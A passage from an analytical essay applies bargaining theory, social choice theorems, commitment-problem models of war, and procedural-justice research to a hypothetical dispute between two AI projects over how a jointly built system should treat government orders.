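The best-known way to choose p comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that bargainers pick the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. For A and B that product is (10p − 4) × (9 − 10p), which is largest when p is 0.65. A then expects 6.5 and B expects 3.5, so each gains 2.5 over its fallback.

The Nash solution can also serve as a forecast. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that if two bargainers take turns making offers and neither minds waiting, their deal approaches this solution. B may still think the deal unfair, because each extra point on A's fallback raises p by 0.05, so A can gain half a point by preparing for a race even if it never races.

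In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made. If only lotteries that the other side would accept are counted, the largest gain is 5 for both A and B, and p is again 0.65. If every lottery is counted, the largest gain is 6 for A and 9 for B, and each side gets a third of it when p is 0.6.

The two solutions differ more clearly when the bargainers feel differently about risk. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example in which two agents divide a pie. One values every slice equally, while the other's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, so it values each further slice less. The Nash solution gives the first agent 66.7 per cent of the pie, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8 per cent. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026)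 says the Nash solution tends to react more strongly to one player's bargaining advantage, and mentions some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions also respond differently when some options are ruled out. Suppose A and B first agree to exclude any p above 0.8. The Nash solution stays at 0.65, because removing options it wouldn't have selected doesn't change it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, counting only acceptable lotteries, falls to about 0.62, because A's best possible outcome is now worse. Under that rule, B has a reason to fight over which proposals the parties may discuss.

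B could also defend the fair coin by appealing to the equal loss solution, one of several that *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) sets out. Under this solution, both sides fall short of their best possible outcome by the same amount. That outcome is worth 10 to each project, so the solution sets p at 0.5, regardless of their fallbacks.

| Rule | Chance of X | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
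| Lottery weighted by population | 0.2 | 2 (stays out) | 8 |
| Equal loss, or a fair coin | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, counting every lottery | 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| Nash | 0.65 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Maximising total value can't determine which lottery to use, because every lottery is worth 10 to A and B combined. If Y were worth 11 to B, maximising the total would mean choosing Y every time, and A would leave. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) observes that different ways of combining values are likely to favour different people, so choosing among them is itself a value judgement.

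All the rules in the table except the first give both projects more than their fallbacks. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses artificial agents to test whether reasonable parties would therefore settle on one of those rules. In one of its games, two players get nothing unless they choose the same composer. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. An agent that wants the largest total will choose Bach, and one that wants to protect the worse-off player will choose Stravinsky. Under the Nash standard, the players would toss a coin to decide between the two.

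The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the agents typically cooperated with partners they had never met. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with a new partner that shared their standard of fairness, and much worse with one that had a different standard. In a game about collecting coins, some agents classified a partner's attempt to be fair as cheating and punished it. A and B could easily make the same mistake if each took the other's preferred rule for an attempt to rig the procedure.

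Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a list of acceptable standards instead of a single one. Each agent first checks whether its partner is following a different standard. If so, it picks again from its own list, and it punishes only what still looks like cheating. In the composer game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no standard in common. However, flexible agents are easy to exploit. If A would accept 0.5, 0.6 or 0.65 and B will accept only 0.5, they end up at 0.5. If both projects anticipate this and each insists on its own preferred standard, they get their fallbacks.

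Each of these agents knew exactly what every outcome was worth to the other, an advantage that A and B would lack. Having AI systems negotiate for A and B may not help much yet. According to *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), AI negotiators tend to accept deals when another deal would be better for both sides.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

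Two famous theorems are sometimes taken to prove that no fair procedure exists. They prove something narrower.

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Arrow required such a rule to work for any set of rankings, to put one option above another whenever everyone does, and to order any two options using only people's rankings of those two. He proved that the only rules that meet all these conditions make one participant a dictator.

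Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when X and Y are the only options, because majority voting then meets his conditions. A and B's only problem is that they tie. Suppose a third project joins and proposes option Z, under which each government sets the rule for its own territory. A ranks the options X, Y, Z, B ranks them Y, Z, X, and the third project ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three projects prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each option loses to another, so if the projects vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

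The Nash solution avoids Arrow's theorem by violating the last of his conditions. It uses more than rankings, because it compares every outcome with the fallbacks. But *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), which treats whatever a bargaining rule selects as the group's favourite, concludes that neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is consistent with rationality. The example of A and B suggests one reason. A machine that maximises expected value never ranks a lottery strictly above both of its possible outcomes, yet the Nash solution ranks a lottery with a p of 0.65 above the certainty of either X or Y. A and B may therefore have to hold the lottery first and give the machine its goal afterwards.

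The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to any rule that uses no chance, can produce three or more different outcomes and doesn't make anyone a dictator. Under any such rule, a participant will in some situations do better by misreporting its preferences.

A lottery between X and Y with a fixed p also escapes this theorem, because neither project can gain by naming the option it dislikes. But if the projects use the Nash solution to choose p, each can gain by overstating its fallback, which it knows better than anyone else. If A claims that its fallback is worth 6 instead of 4, p rises from 0.65 to 0.75. If B replies by claiming 3 instead of 1, p returns to 0.65. If they go on to claim 7 and 4, no lottery is acceptable under the rule, and the projects get no deal even though both wanted one. Inspectors who could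 measure each project's actual progress would help.

A and B could still agree under these theorems, but the loser can always find a real defect in the rule used, at least when there are three or more options.

The same theory now informs work on training AI systems, where developers have to combine many people's judgements into one model. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, surveys proofs of which training methods violate which conditions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) criticises the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, for its poor guarantees of meeting such conditions.

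Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, study machines that combine several moral theories, giving some more weight in certain circumstances. They show that such a machine can reject an option that all the theories prefer, which violates Arrow's least controversial condition, that a unanimous preference should prevail. They trace this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data reverses when the parts are combined.

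Something similar could happen if A decided how the system treats military orders and B decided how it treats police orders. Suppose a proposed change would make A lose 1 point on military orders and gain 2 on police orders, while B would gain 2 on military orders and lose 1 on police orders. Both would gain overall, but each would block the change in its own area.

### Betting on who is right

So far A and B have wanted different things but agreed on the odds. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider parties who also hold different beliefs and want one machine to act for them all. They look for efficient policies, which cannot be changed to benefit one party without making another worse off.

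A theorem of John Harsanyi's implies that if the parties share their beliefs, an efficient machine gives each party's interests a fixed weight and maximises the weighted sum. Critch and Russell show that fixed weights are not enough when beliefs differ. An efficient machine must then judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the machine later observed.

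In one example, a machine will divide a cake that Alice and Bob haven't seen yet. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them and the whole cake is worth 30, whatever its colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure that it's red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it's green. They could agree to split the cake equally, for 20 each. But if the machine gives the whole cake to Alice when it's red and to Bob when it's green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. A machine that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's interests can't give them both that much.

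A and B could bet in the same way. Suppose they start with equal weights of 0.5 and agree to consult an assembly of citizens from many countries. A thinks it 90 per cent likely that the assembly will favour refusal, and B thinks it 30 per cent likely. If the assembly does favour refusal, the machine multiplies A's weight by 0.9 and B's by 0.3, which gives 0.45 and 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With 10 points at stake on each side, the machine then chooses X outright because A has more weight, rather than choosing X with a probability of 0.75. If the assembly had favoured obedience, which A thought 10 per cent likely and B thought 70 per cent likely, the weights would have been 0.125 and 0.875, and the machine would have chosen Y.

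Before the assembly meets, both projects prefer this plan to the Nash lottery. A expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, compared with 6.5 from the lottery, and B expects 0.7 × 10 = 7, compared with 3.5. These expectations add up to 16 points, but the prize is worth only 10. Each project expects to do well because it thinks the other is mistaken about the assembly. The economist Philippe Mongin called this sort of agreement spurious unanimity, and doubted that it deserves the respect people usually give to unanimous consent.

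Once the assembly has favoured refusal, B gets nothing, while its fallback was worth 1, so it regrets the bet and the commitment problem returns. Critch and Russell say that contracts like this could lead to more successful negotiations, provided that the parties remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled, but their theorem doesn't show that the parties would remain willing.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is also a bet of this kind, but on the extrapolation rather than the assembly. Yudkowsky's two scientists were in effect betting on the facts about the electron.

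Critch's main motivation, according to the paper, is to prevent an arms race between nations that can't agree on what a jointly owned system should do. But the result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. MIRI, the research institute where Critch then worked, noted in its summary of an earlier version that the result also needs some way to make the parties report their beliefs honestly, and that it ignores differences in their fallbacks. For instance, choosing X for certain is an efficient policy, but B would never agree to it.

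MIRI also pointed out that the scheme greatly favours whoever is better at predicting what the machine will observe. That will often be the project with the better AI. After a second observation with the same odds as the first, A's weight would be 0.9 and B's would be 0.1. B would be wise to ask for a minimum weight, even though that would give up some of the gains from betting.

### A parliament with extremists in it

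CEV still needs a way to combine people's wishes when their improved selves disagree. In his Arbital entry, Yudkowsky borrows one from Nick Bostrom, who devised it for a single person who can't decide which moral theory is right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, worked it out in more detail. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes.

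Expecting a lottery gives a majority a reason to bargain. Suppose A has 60 delegates, B has 40, and a proposed compromise is worth 7 to each side. Under ordinary voting, A's delegates would ignore the compromise and pass X. If they expect a lottery, voting for X is worth only 6 to A, and voting for Y only 4 to B, so both sides do better by backing the compromise.

Newberry and Ord don't want the lottery to take place, since it might select something that almost everyone hates. In their version, the delegates expect a lottery, but the option with the most votes wins. This works for imaginary delegates in one person's head, but Newberry and Ord concede that real parliaments would see through it, and a government that knew it had 60 votes out of 100 would have no reason to compromise. Bostrom called the model far from complete. In a passage quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary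 Model for moral uncertainty*, he adds that he would want to forbid the delegates to blackmail each other, but has no full specification of what that means.

According to Arbital, the parliament is appealing because a small group can use its limited influence on what it cares about most. Vegans, for example, could protect animals without taking over the whole process, because few people would care strongly about being allowed to hurt animals. Thomas Cederborg noticed that the same feature rewards people who want to do harm.

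*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a thought experiment in which a tiny number of fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer. Without a deal, their delegates vote for the worst punishment that a superintelligence can devise. The other delegates believe that each vote adds to an option's chance of winning, so they will agree to a lesser punishment to get those votes withdrawn. The lesser punishment can be almost unimaginably bad, provided the AI can devise something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for every heretic, each designed so that the heretic cares about it as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

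Yudkowsky restated the objection in 2023 with simpler numbers. In his example, 1 per cent of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, who would find it 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the talks fail, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. The majority then has a 99 per cent chance of heaven, worth 1, and a 1 per cent chance of hell, worth −100. The expected value is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The majority would therefore do better to hand over the entire future in return for being left out of hell. Yudkowsky conceded the point and added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

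One commenter on Cederborg's post replied that true fanatics are rare, and that people who advocate eternal torture are confused and would probably abandon the idea on reflection. That may be right, but it relies on a prediction about human nature to fix a flaw in the rules. Cederborg answered that the parliament would favour whoever most wanted to hurt others, whatever population it represented. He also thought the scheme was probably politically impossible now that people know of the flaw, including in negotiations between a few governments.

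Another commenter pointed out that a very strong party might prefer to crush its opponents and negotiate with whoever is left, or to sign now and break the deal later. This point matters more to A and B, and choosing a different imaginary baseline doesn't change it.

Using the real fallbacks as the baseline keeps fanatics from gaining power just by existing, but a party can still gain by making threats. If B can credibly threaten to sabotage A's data centres, cutting A's fallback from 4 to 2, p in the Nash solution falls from 0.65 to 0.55. B benefits from being able to do harm even if it doesn't want to. A and B would therefore need to agree on which threats count, and they may also disagree about that, for example about whether A's lead is an achievement or a threat.

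Cederborg's remedy is for the AI to ignore any preference about a person unless it amounts to concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of the AI considering it. This would remove the threat from the fanatics, but it would hardly be neutral between A and B. Wanting the system to obey an order against a citizen is a preference about that citizen, who is unlikely to approve of the AI considering it. The rule would therefore come close to choosing X, so B would have strong reason to reject it.

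A limit on harm might be easier to negotiate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* derives training methods that maximise total welfare subject to bounds on the harm to any individual or group, and tests them on people's preferences about matters such as kidney allocation and food donations. Such a bound guarantees a minimum, but it doesn't settle who decides what counts as harm, which is much of the dispute between A and B.

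### Models in which parties can refuse

Most methods for combining values produce one answer for everyone and assume that everyone will accept it. The model in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) lets participants refuse. Each participant has a set of values, with weights for how much each value matters and scores for how well each option serves it. Each also has a limit on how far it will move from its own position. The algorithm links participants who are close enough to tolerate each other, gradually moves them closer together, and breaks a link whenever the gap exceeds either side's limit. It may end with one agreement or several.

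The researchers applied the model to 36 countries, using answers from the 2017 European Values Study about religion, divorce and same-sex parents. When they assumed little willingness to concede, the countries formed 11 groups. With moderate willingness, they formed two groups, one mainly of Eastern European countries together with Italy and Portugal, and the other mainly of Western European countries. With greater willingness, all 36 reached a single agreement. The results were similar for 876 people in a Dutch consultation on energy policy, who formed 45 groups at the lowest willingness to concede and one at the highest.

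Participants ended up closer to their own values than under methods that force a single agreement, roughly as one would expect with smaller groups. This is more useful to countries that can each follow their own rule than to A and B, who are building one system.

The number of groups depended heavily on how far the countries would concede. The survey hadn't included a question about this, so Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues set the limits on concessions themselves, using the distances between the countries' positions.

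## Models of when the loser complies

Suppose A and B agree to the fair coin toss, and it picks Y. Complying is now worth 0 to A, while leaving and finishing a system alone is worth 4. A signed because it expected 5 from the toss, but now that the toss is over, A needs some other reason to comply.

### What later disputes are worth

One possible reason to comply is that A and B will have more disputes. Suppose they have one every round, always with the same stakes, and settle each with a fair coin toss. If either ever defies a result, the arrangement ends for good and both get only their fallbacks from then on. Walking out now leaves A 4 points better off this round. But in each later round it gets 4 instead of the 5 it could expect from the coin, so it loses 1 point a round.

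Suppose A values a point in the next round at a fraction d of a point today, a point in the round after that at d², and so on. The sum d + d² + d³ + … equals d/(1 − d). A complies if this sum is at least 4, so d must be at least 0.8.

B, by contrast, gives up only 1 point by complying when it loses, and staying in earns it 4 more points in each later round (5 instead of 1). It therefore complies if d is at least 0.2.

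A floor for the loser makes a large difference. Suppose it comes out of the winner's share, so that the loser gets 3 and the winner gets 7. A still expects 5 from each toss, but complying after a loss now leaves it only 1 point below its fallback, which equals its expected gain in each later round. Its threshold falls to 0.5. B will comply even if it gives the future no weight, because losing still gives it more than its fallback.

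The same method works for other lotteries. The threshold is always (F − L) / (E − L), where F is the party's fallback payoff, L is the loser's payoff, and E is the party's expected payoff from a toss.

| Terms | A complies if d is at least | B complies if d is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, no floor | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fair coin, loser gets 3 and winner gets 7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| X with probability 0.65, no floor | 0.62 | 0.29 |
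| X with probability 0.8, no floor | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Nash lottery, with p at 0.65, is easier for A to accept than the fair coin because A has more to lose by ending it. If A and B cared only about making their promises hold, and had no floor, they would raise p to 0.8, where A expects 8 and B expects 2. Their fallbacks have the same ratio, so the most durable lottery also rewards A for having the better fallback. The floor lowers A's threshold to 0.5 while both sides still expect 5, which makes it a much better way for B to secure A's compliance.

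How demanding the 0.8 threshold is depends on how often disputes come up. If they come up once a year, A can discount the future by up to 20 per cent a year and still comply. If they come up once in ten years, the limit falls to about 2 per cent a year, or about 7 per cent with the floor. The fraction d also has to account for the chance that there is no next round. If A discounts by 5 per cent a round and sees a 20 per cent chance that the arrangement collapses before the next one, d is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, which is below the threshold, so A walks out.

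The calculation also assumes that B would refuse to deal with A again after A walked out. But both would gain by starting over, so A may expect B to take it back. If B did so after a single round, A would give up at most 1 point to save 4, and it would walk out every time it lost. Even with d at 0.95, B would have to keep A out for five rounds to deter this, and B would lose 4 points in each of them.

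### A single decision that nobody can undo

Now suppose that the coin toss permanently decides how the system treats government orders, and the system will stop anyone from changing the result. If A loses, it has no later rounds to protect, so it walks out, because leaving gives it 4 and complying gives it 0. B would also walk out if it lost, since leaving would give it 1 rather than 0. Both can see this in advance, so neither has much reason to trust the other's signature, even though both would prefer the coin toss to a race.

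The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), illustrates this kind of commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise to leave the other alone. The prospect of meeting again many times doesn't solve the problem, because a man who has been shot can't retaliate. Repetition protects A and B only if the one betrayed will still be strong enough to retaliate.

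Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, applies similar reasoning to disputes over things that nobody can divide, which is how A and B see the choice between X and Y. If two states would fight over such a prize, both would do better with a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would, since a lottery destroys nothing. So there is always some lottery that both prefer to fighting, but there may be no way to hold the loser to the result. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which is cheaper than going to court but of little use if the loser can go to court anyway.

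A larger floor could solve the problem in principle. A and B could guarantee each other the value of their fallbacks, 4 and 1, and toss the coin for the remaining 5 points. A would end up with 9 or 4, and B with 1 or 6. On average A gets 6.5 and B gets 3.5, as in the Nash lottery, but whoever loses the toss would do no better by walking out.

This works only if some concession is worth 4 points to A when A thinks it is helping to build a machine that will commit grave wrongs. Extra computing power may not be enough. The winner also has to keep its promise. If B wins and Y takes effect before B has delivered the concessions it promised A, B has a reason not to deliver them. The winner would therefore have to deliver the concessions before the system starts running, or at the same moment.

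### What a widening lead does

The fallbacks have been fixed so far, but a project's fallback can rise as its technological lead grows. With a fair coin and no floor, A's threshold is its fallback divided by 5. When the fallback rises from 4 to 4.5, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and once the fallback passes 5, A won't comply however patient it is.

B can see this coming and may act before A does. Powell gives a general condition for when it will, which a made-up case can illustrate. Suppose A and B share 10 points a year and value each year at 0.9 of the one before, so the whole future is worth 100 today. B can still sabotage A's data centres, which would start a fight that leaves A with 40 and B with 30 and destroys the rest. In a year, A will be far enough ahead to secure 90 without B's agreement.

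Both sides would prefer an equal split for ever, worth 50 to each, to fighting. But B knows that next year A won't settle for less than 90, which leaves 10 for B, worth 9 today. Even if A also offers all 10 of this year's points, B gets only 19. B therefore does better to start the fight now, although both sides know exactly what each will get and neither wants to fight for its own sake. In Powell's terms, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides could save by not fighting.

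In cases like this, according to Fearon, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack by its rival. He gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it wasn't worth proposing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's analysis to argue that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

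Fearon points out that the rising side can have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, since this may prevent an attack. Similarly, European powers that gained territory once let their rivals make compensating gains. A could share chips or research with B, or slow down. In the made-up case, a deal is possible only if A keeps what it can secure next year below about 78 points. This is a lot to ask of a project whose government regards a large lead as its best protection, and it helps only if B can see that A has held back.

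The result of a dispute can itself also shift power. Powell mentions the Golan Heights and Czechoslovakia at the time of the Munich crisis, where whoever held the territory would be stronger in the next round of bargaining. A dispute over which project trains the next model may be similar, since the loser would give up both that decision and some of its power to resist the next one.

### Why a long future is a mixed blessing

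If compliance depends on later rounds, A and B might try to make their agreement last as long as possible. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) shows that this has a drawback. He models states that first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then continuously decide whether to keep to the deal they chose.

In this model, a state keeps to a deal if r × Δ ≤ ln((a + c)/(a − z)). Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, Δ is the time the other side takes to notice cheating and respond, a is what the state gains by cheating in the meantime, c is what it loses when there is no cooperation, and z is its share of the benefits of the deal. Deals are therefore easier to keep when states care more about the future, when each side notices and responds to cheating sooner, and when neither side's share is too small.

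Suppose the total benefit is 1 a year, a = 10, c = 1 and r = 10 per cent. A state with half the benefit will keep to the deal as long as the other side would notice cheating within about 18 months. If it gets only a fifth, the limit is about 14 months. This is another argument for a floor, though Fearon adds that a weaker state will accept a worse deal because it has more to fear from having no deal.

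The trouble comes earlier, when the states choose a deal. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and the longer the deal will last, the more the better terms are worth. In one of Fearon's examples, each state loses 5 units a year without a deal, and the better deal is worth 1 unit a year more than the worse one. In the version of the game with the most delay, states that discount the future by 10 per cent a year take an average of one year to agree. The same formula gives two years at 5 per cent and ten years at 1 per cent.

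A and B would feel this pressure if A wanted p at 0.65 and B wanted it at 0.5. The difference is worth 1.5 points in a single dispute, but over an endless series it is worth 7.5 points if d is 0.8 and 30 points if d is 0.95. Fixing p for only a few years should make agreement quicker, but the loser of an early dispute would then have fewer later rounds to look forward to.

Fearon's result isn't universal. The states in his model can choose between only two deals, and he concedes that there is no clear theoretical answer when they can make any offer. Still, A and B could fail to agree even if both would have kept their word.

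The model also gives reason for some caution about the good record of compliance with treaties. States that expect cheating have no reason to negotiate seriously, so they may sign something vague or nothing at all. The agreements that do get made are mostly ones the parties expected to keep. Their high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if rivals signed a much more demanding agreement.

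### Why losers obey elections

Elections are a familiar case of people with conflicting values obeying a result they dislike. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski explains this without assuming that the losers feel a duty to obey. He imagines a possibly biased coin deciding who governs. The losers could do better in the short run by rebelling, but they comply if they have a good enough chance of winning later and enough to gain when they do. The winners toss the coin again when their term ends because refusing might provoke a rebellion. A makes the same calculation with a threshold of 0.8, except that Przeworski also considers whether the winner will allow a next round.

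Przeworski adds that a constitution puts a floor under the loser by limiting what the winner can take. But no constitution can cover every question, and somebody has to decide the rest. If one side always held that power, it could use it to weaken its opponents until they could no longer resist. He thinks this is why parties let control alternate. A and B have the same difficulty with whoever operates their system day to day. Even if they settle X and Y fairly, the operator will decide many smaller matters that no agreement mentions, and it may use those decisions to strengthen its own position.

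Przeworski's evidence comes from democracies up to the 1990s. Where income per head was under $1,000 (in 1985 prices), a democracy had an expected life of about eight years. No democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, at $6,055. Przeworski (2005), in *Democracy as an equilibrium*, attributes the survival of democracy in richer countries to how much people in developed societies have to lose by turning against it. Democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature.

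Wealth might also help A and B, if AI makes both so rich that fighting would be a terrible waste. But a side whose technological lead gives it permanent control resembles the dominant party. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* concludes from Przeworski's work that all democracies are fragile in principle, even old ones such as the United States, because they survive only while powerful groups keep behaving in a somewhat surprising way.

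*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) turns Przeworski's idea into a formula. Suppose a rebellion would destroy a fifth of what the parties are competing for, and the rich would win it 70 per cent of the time. Both sides then do better with elections than with rebellion if the rich win between 56 and 76 per cent of the elections. So each side's chances at the polls must be fairly close to its chances in a fight, much as A and B's most durable lottery follows their fallbacks.

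Fearon then objects that this doesn't explain why anyone holds elections. A real coin would be better, because the parties could adjust its odds to match their strength. He thinks elections instead help citizens coordinate protests. A citizen who suspects the ruler of stealing won't protest alone, and may not know whether others have noticed. But everyone notices a cancelled election at once, so they all know when to act.

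This may be the more useful lesson for A and B. B doesn't need a ruling to notice that A has openly walked out, but chip makers, allied governments and A's own engineers might each be willing to act against A only if the others did. If A publicly defied a public ruling, they would have a common signal, which a broken private understanding might not give them. That would make A's fallback less attractive, provided A still depended on these groups and they weren't all on its side.

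### Deposits, stages and shared control

If the prospect of later rounds isn't enough to make the loser comply, A and B could reduce what the loser gains by walking out. The most direct way is a deposit that a party forfeits if it defies the result. For a single decision, A's deposit has to be worth at least 4 and B's at least 1. When disputes recur, a smaller deposit is enough. A deposit of 2 lowers A's threshold from 0.8 to about 0.67, and a deposit of 3 lowers it to 0.5. If A would regret breaking its word because it accepts the procedure as binding, the regret has the same effect as a deposit, without a third party having to hold anything.

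A deposit needs a holder that A can't bribe or overpower and that can tell defiance from an honest disagreement about what the ruling means. The deposit must also keep its value to A after A walks out. Money in a foreign bank is therefore a poor deposit for a project that expects its superintelligence to make it richer than any bank.

Dividing the decision into stages reduces the loser's temptation to walk out at each one. A and B might split their dispute into ten types of government order, each worth a tenth of the total, and toss a coin for each. A would then lose only 0.4 on a lost toss, instead of 4. This isn't enough by itself if both know which toss is last. The loser of that toss will walk out, so the loser of the toss before it has no future cooperation to preserve and will walk out too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier toss. Fearon (1998) gives this effect little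 weight in practice, since a small change in the assumptions, such as uncertainty about the final date, can remove it. A and B can also combine stages with a deposit, and A would then need to put up only 0.4, because the deposit has to cover only one stage.

Settling a dispute in stages requires that the parties can divide the decision and that winning an early stage doesn't help either side with the rest. Ten types of order might meet that condition, but ten steps towards giving one side control of the system wouldn't, because each step would help that side win the next.

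A and B could also share control of what they need to carry out any decision, for example by placing the chips in a third country or splitting the access keys so that neither can run the system alone. If this reduced A's fallback from 4 to 1, its threshold with a fair coin would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. But A would give up a bargaining advantage before the first toss. With both fallbacks at 1, the Nash solution sets p at 0.5 and A expects 5 instead of 6.5, so it would probably want something in return for signing.

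Shared control also gives the loser a new way to resist. A might be unable to run X alone, but it could stop B from running Y by refusing to turn its key. If any two of three keys were enough, the winner and a third keyholder could proceed without the loser. This assumes that both projects trust the third party not to side with their rival, and that neither has a secret copy of the system or enough chips elsewhere to build another. The proposed charters for joint projects cover in more detail how to check for hidden copies and chips.

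### AI systems that carry out the result

All these remedies leave the loser with a choice after the toss and try to make compliance the better option. A and B might instead remove the choice by building a system that runs X or Y according to the result, regardless of what either of them tells it afterwards. A would then decide only once, before the toss, when the coin is worth 5 and its fallback is worth 4. A would sign, and d wouldn't matter. Such a system could also enforce the bets that Critch and Russell describe.

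The unbreakable contracts that Forethought expects from superintelligence would be of this kind. For them to work, developers must be able to give a system a chosen commitment and be sure that it will keep it. The If Anyone Builds It page denies that anyone can yet do this for a superintelligence. Each project must also be able to check that the system it inspected is the one that will run, since A could show B one program and use another. Neither project can be allowed to keep a second system powerful enough to overrule the first. Finally, A and B must write the agreement well enough that they are willing to let a machine interpret it in cases they never thought of.

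A and B also need to trust each other's promises while they are still racing, but the machines that could guarantee those promises may arrive only when one of them has won. The winner might then have little reason to bind itself. If they rely on less capable machines before then, the one that pulls ahead may be able to break the commitment.

A system that nobody can stop will also carry out a mistaken ruling. If A and B keep a way to stop it, they face the problem of the Last Judge again, because the loser can always call the result an error. Requiring both to agree to a stop would prevent the loser from acting alone, but it would also let the winner block the correction of an error that favours it.

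Unbreakable commitments also make threats more credible. Forethought notes that the victim of a threat may consider the world worse because the threat was made, even if nobody carries it out. It is unsure whether everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or whether such a system would last. A and B would therefore want to agree on which commitments are allowed before either can make an irreversible one.

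### Simulated contests

People who discuss bargaining between AI systems sometimes suggest that rivals could simulate a war and bind themselves to the outcome. Suppose two rivals, A and B, want a prize worth 10. A would win a real war 70 per cent of the time, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize, so A can expect 5.6 from fighting and B 2.4. If they simulate the war instead, nothing is destroyed, and they can expect 7 and 3. Przeworski thinks that voting already does something similar. When people are about equally strong, the vote count roughly indicates who would win a fight, and the losers can see from it how much opposition a rebellion would face.

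A simulation could be especially helpful if A and B disagree about their chances. Overconfidence can rule out every lottery, and a simulation that both trusted might correct it. But they would have to give it accurate information. Fearon (1995) describes how Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew much more about both armies, but it couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. The Russians would also have had no reason to believe unsupported claims about the quality of its forces. A and B would need a machine that could examine their secrets, detect lies and reveal only the result. A project with a hidden advantage might still prefer to hide it and fight.

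Even a perfect simulation doesn't make the loser comply. If B loses one simulated contest, it gets 0, but it would still have a 30 per cent chance in a real one, worth 2.4. B then needs the same reasons to comply as the loser of a coin toss. Dividing the prize according to the odds would solve this, because B would get 3, more than it could expect from fighting. But A and B turned to a procedure because they couldn't divide the choice between X and Y. They would still need concessions large enough to make up the difference, or a machine that both trust to carry out the result.

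## Experiments on whether a fair procedure makes losing acceptable

If project A regards a procedure as binding, it will regret breaking its word, which gives it a reason not to walk out. We can't work out from a model how strong that reason is. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair, and most have concluded that they do. But the procedure looks much less important in experiments that also measure the effect of winning.

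### A trial with one's own advocate

John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, started this research with *Procedural Justice* (1975), a book of laboratory experiments on students. They compared an adversary trial, in which each side has its own lawyer, with an inquisitorial one, in which the court gathers the evidence. In one experiment, participants stood trial for business espionage. Some believed they were guilty, some believed they were innocent, and the rest did not know. Both the participants and the observers had a higher opinion of the adversary trial, according to Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of the book, also titled *Procedural Justice*.

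Students from the United States, England, France and Germany all chose the adversary trial, although French and German courts give the judge a larger role. People who didn't yet know which side of the case they would be on also chose it.

B might also want an adversary hearing because it may reduce the effect of a judge's prejudice. Thibaut and Walker prejudiced half of their judges by reading them earlier cases in which similar conduct was mostly unlawful. All the judges then heard 50 facts, 25 for each side. The prejudice affected verdicts less when two opposing advocates presented the facts than when one person presented them all.

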